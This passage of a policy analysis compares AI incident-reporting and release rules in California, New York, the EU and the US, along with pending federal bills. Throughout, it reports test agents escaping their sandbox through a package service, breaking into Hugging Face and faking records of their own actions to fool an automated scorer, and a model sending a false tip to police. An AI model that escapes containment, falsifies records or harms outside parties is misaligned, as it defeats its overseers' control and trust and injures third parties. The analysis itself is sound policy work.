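| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
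| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for such a breach |
| US practices of October 2026 | Nobody is bound | A control incident | Depends on the incident |

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is when someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and this results in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

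The Hugging Face break-in did not clearly meet any of these. Nobody was hurt, the agents did not steal model weights, and no estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The break-in came closest to the fourth kind, since the agents faked some records of their own actions. But the false records seem to have been aimed at an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that they did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI published what happened, but California did not require it to. New York's law was not yet in force, and its threshold is about as high.

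Both states also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In California, the framework must cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. Each false statement or missed report can cost a developer up to $1 million.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Developers that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other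 way.

The code requires every signatory to assess risks that include offensive cyber capability and loss of control. Its five-day deadline starts when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. For the Hugging Face incident, it would have started around 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet. A short deadline does little good if the developer is slow to notice its model's involvement.

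Anthropic had the same problem on a smaller scale. Hoefer writes that one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay, most of which came before Anthropic detected the tip.

Companies that use agents but don't build them have fewer duties under the AI Act for now. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

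### US government power over releases

The US has no federal law that requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The government nevertheless acted as though it could refuse permission. On 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. It did so using export controls, which normally restrict what a company may send abroad. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's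 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result is a licensing system in practice.

A licensing law would normally state what a developer has to prove and how it can appeal, but neither is public here. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a developer can't easily tell which test result would lead to a withdrawal.

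Incident reporting has a similar status. In October, after Anthropic's disclosures, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, however, the agencies published their voluntary practices, which left reporting to developers' discretion.

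Congress may settle the question. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
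- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature.

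### Do these rules cover internal testing?

Most rules cover products, but the most serious known incidents of overreach happened in tests, mostly with safeguards off. The Forum's brief covers agents in ordinary use. The federal framework calls for examining models shortly before they go on sale, and the MONITOR Act would do the same. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an unreleased model, so a check before release would probably have happened too late or not at all.

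The AI Act has a similar gap because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the code of practice are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, which helps if the model later goes on sale. But a model that a company builds only for its own research may stay outside the rules entirely.

California's law covers internal use, but only where the risk is catastrophic. It binds only developers, so it would not have applied to AISI. The October practices cover both developers and outside evaluators and directly address this kind of testing, but they are voluntary.

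The SAFE AI Act would change the most. Evaluators inside a company might have seen the 27 June alert, and liability would give a developer a financial reason to stop a test that has begun to leak. Neither would guarantee a different result, since OpenAI's own staff saw the alert and let the run continue.

Victims have the least protection. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave them dangerously exposed. The practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. But Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents had broken in, and no rule gives a company in that position a right to the developer's records.

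### The case against stricter rules

Stricter reporting rules could make reports less honest. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. These details help other developers prevent similar incidents, but also help anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write less down. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making early reports confidential or limiting their use in court, though that would make it harder for victims to prove their case.

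A duty to report near-misses could also produce more reports than anyone can read. Johnson writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. If each escape led to a long report, officials might overlook the serious ones. The October practices propose severity scores to deal with this, but the agencies still list the scoring system as future work.

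Technical rules can go out of date, too. According to the October document, new solutions are expected to keep changing the details. OpenAI's test environment would have satisfied a law requiring developers to block agents' direct internet access, but the agents still got out through the package service. Laws can avoid this problem by requiring a result, such as no unauthorised contact with outside systems, and leaving the method to developers, though a result is harder to inspect in advance.

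Release controls are the safeguard that hurts defenders most. When the government made Anthropic withdraw its models in June, the security teams that had just received Mythos 5 also lost access to it for 19 days. A rule in one country also does little about open-weight models from another, and a developer that has to wait for approval may fall behind one that doesn't.

These objections are much stronger against requiring approval for releases than against requiring incident reports. A short confidential notice to a government agency doesn't delay a product or reveal anything to competitors. The thresholds could also stay high enough to exempt small companies, as California's do, while covering any case in which an agent gains access to a system that its operator had closed to it. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to send a notice in June 2026, when only its own systems were affected.
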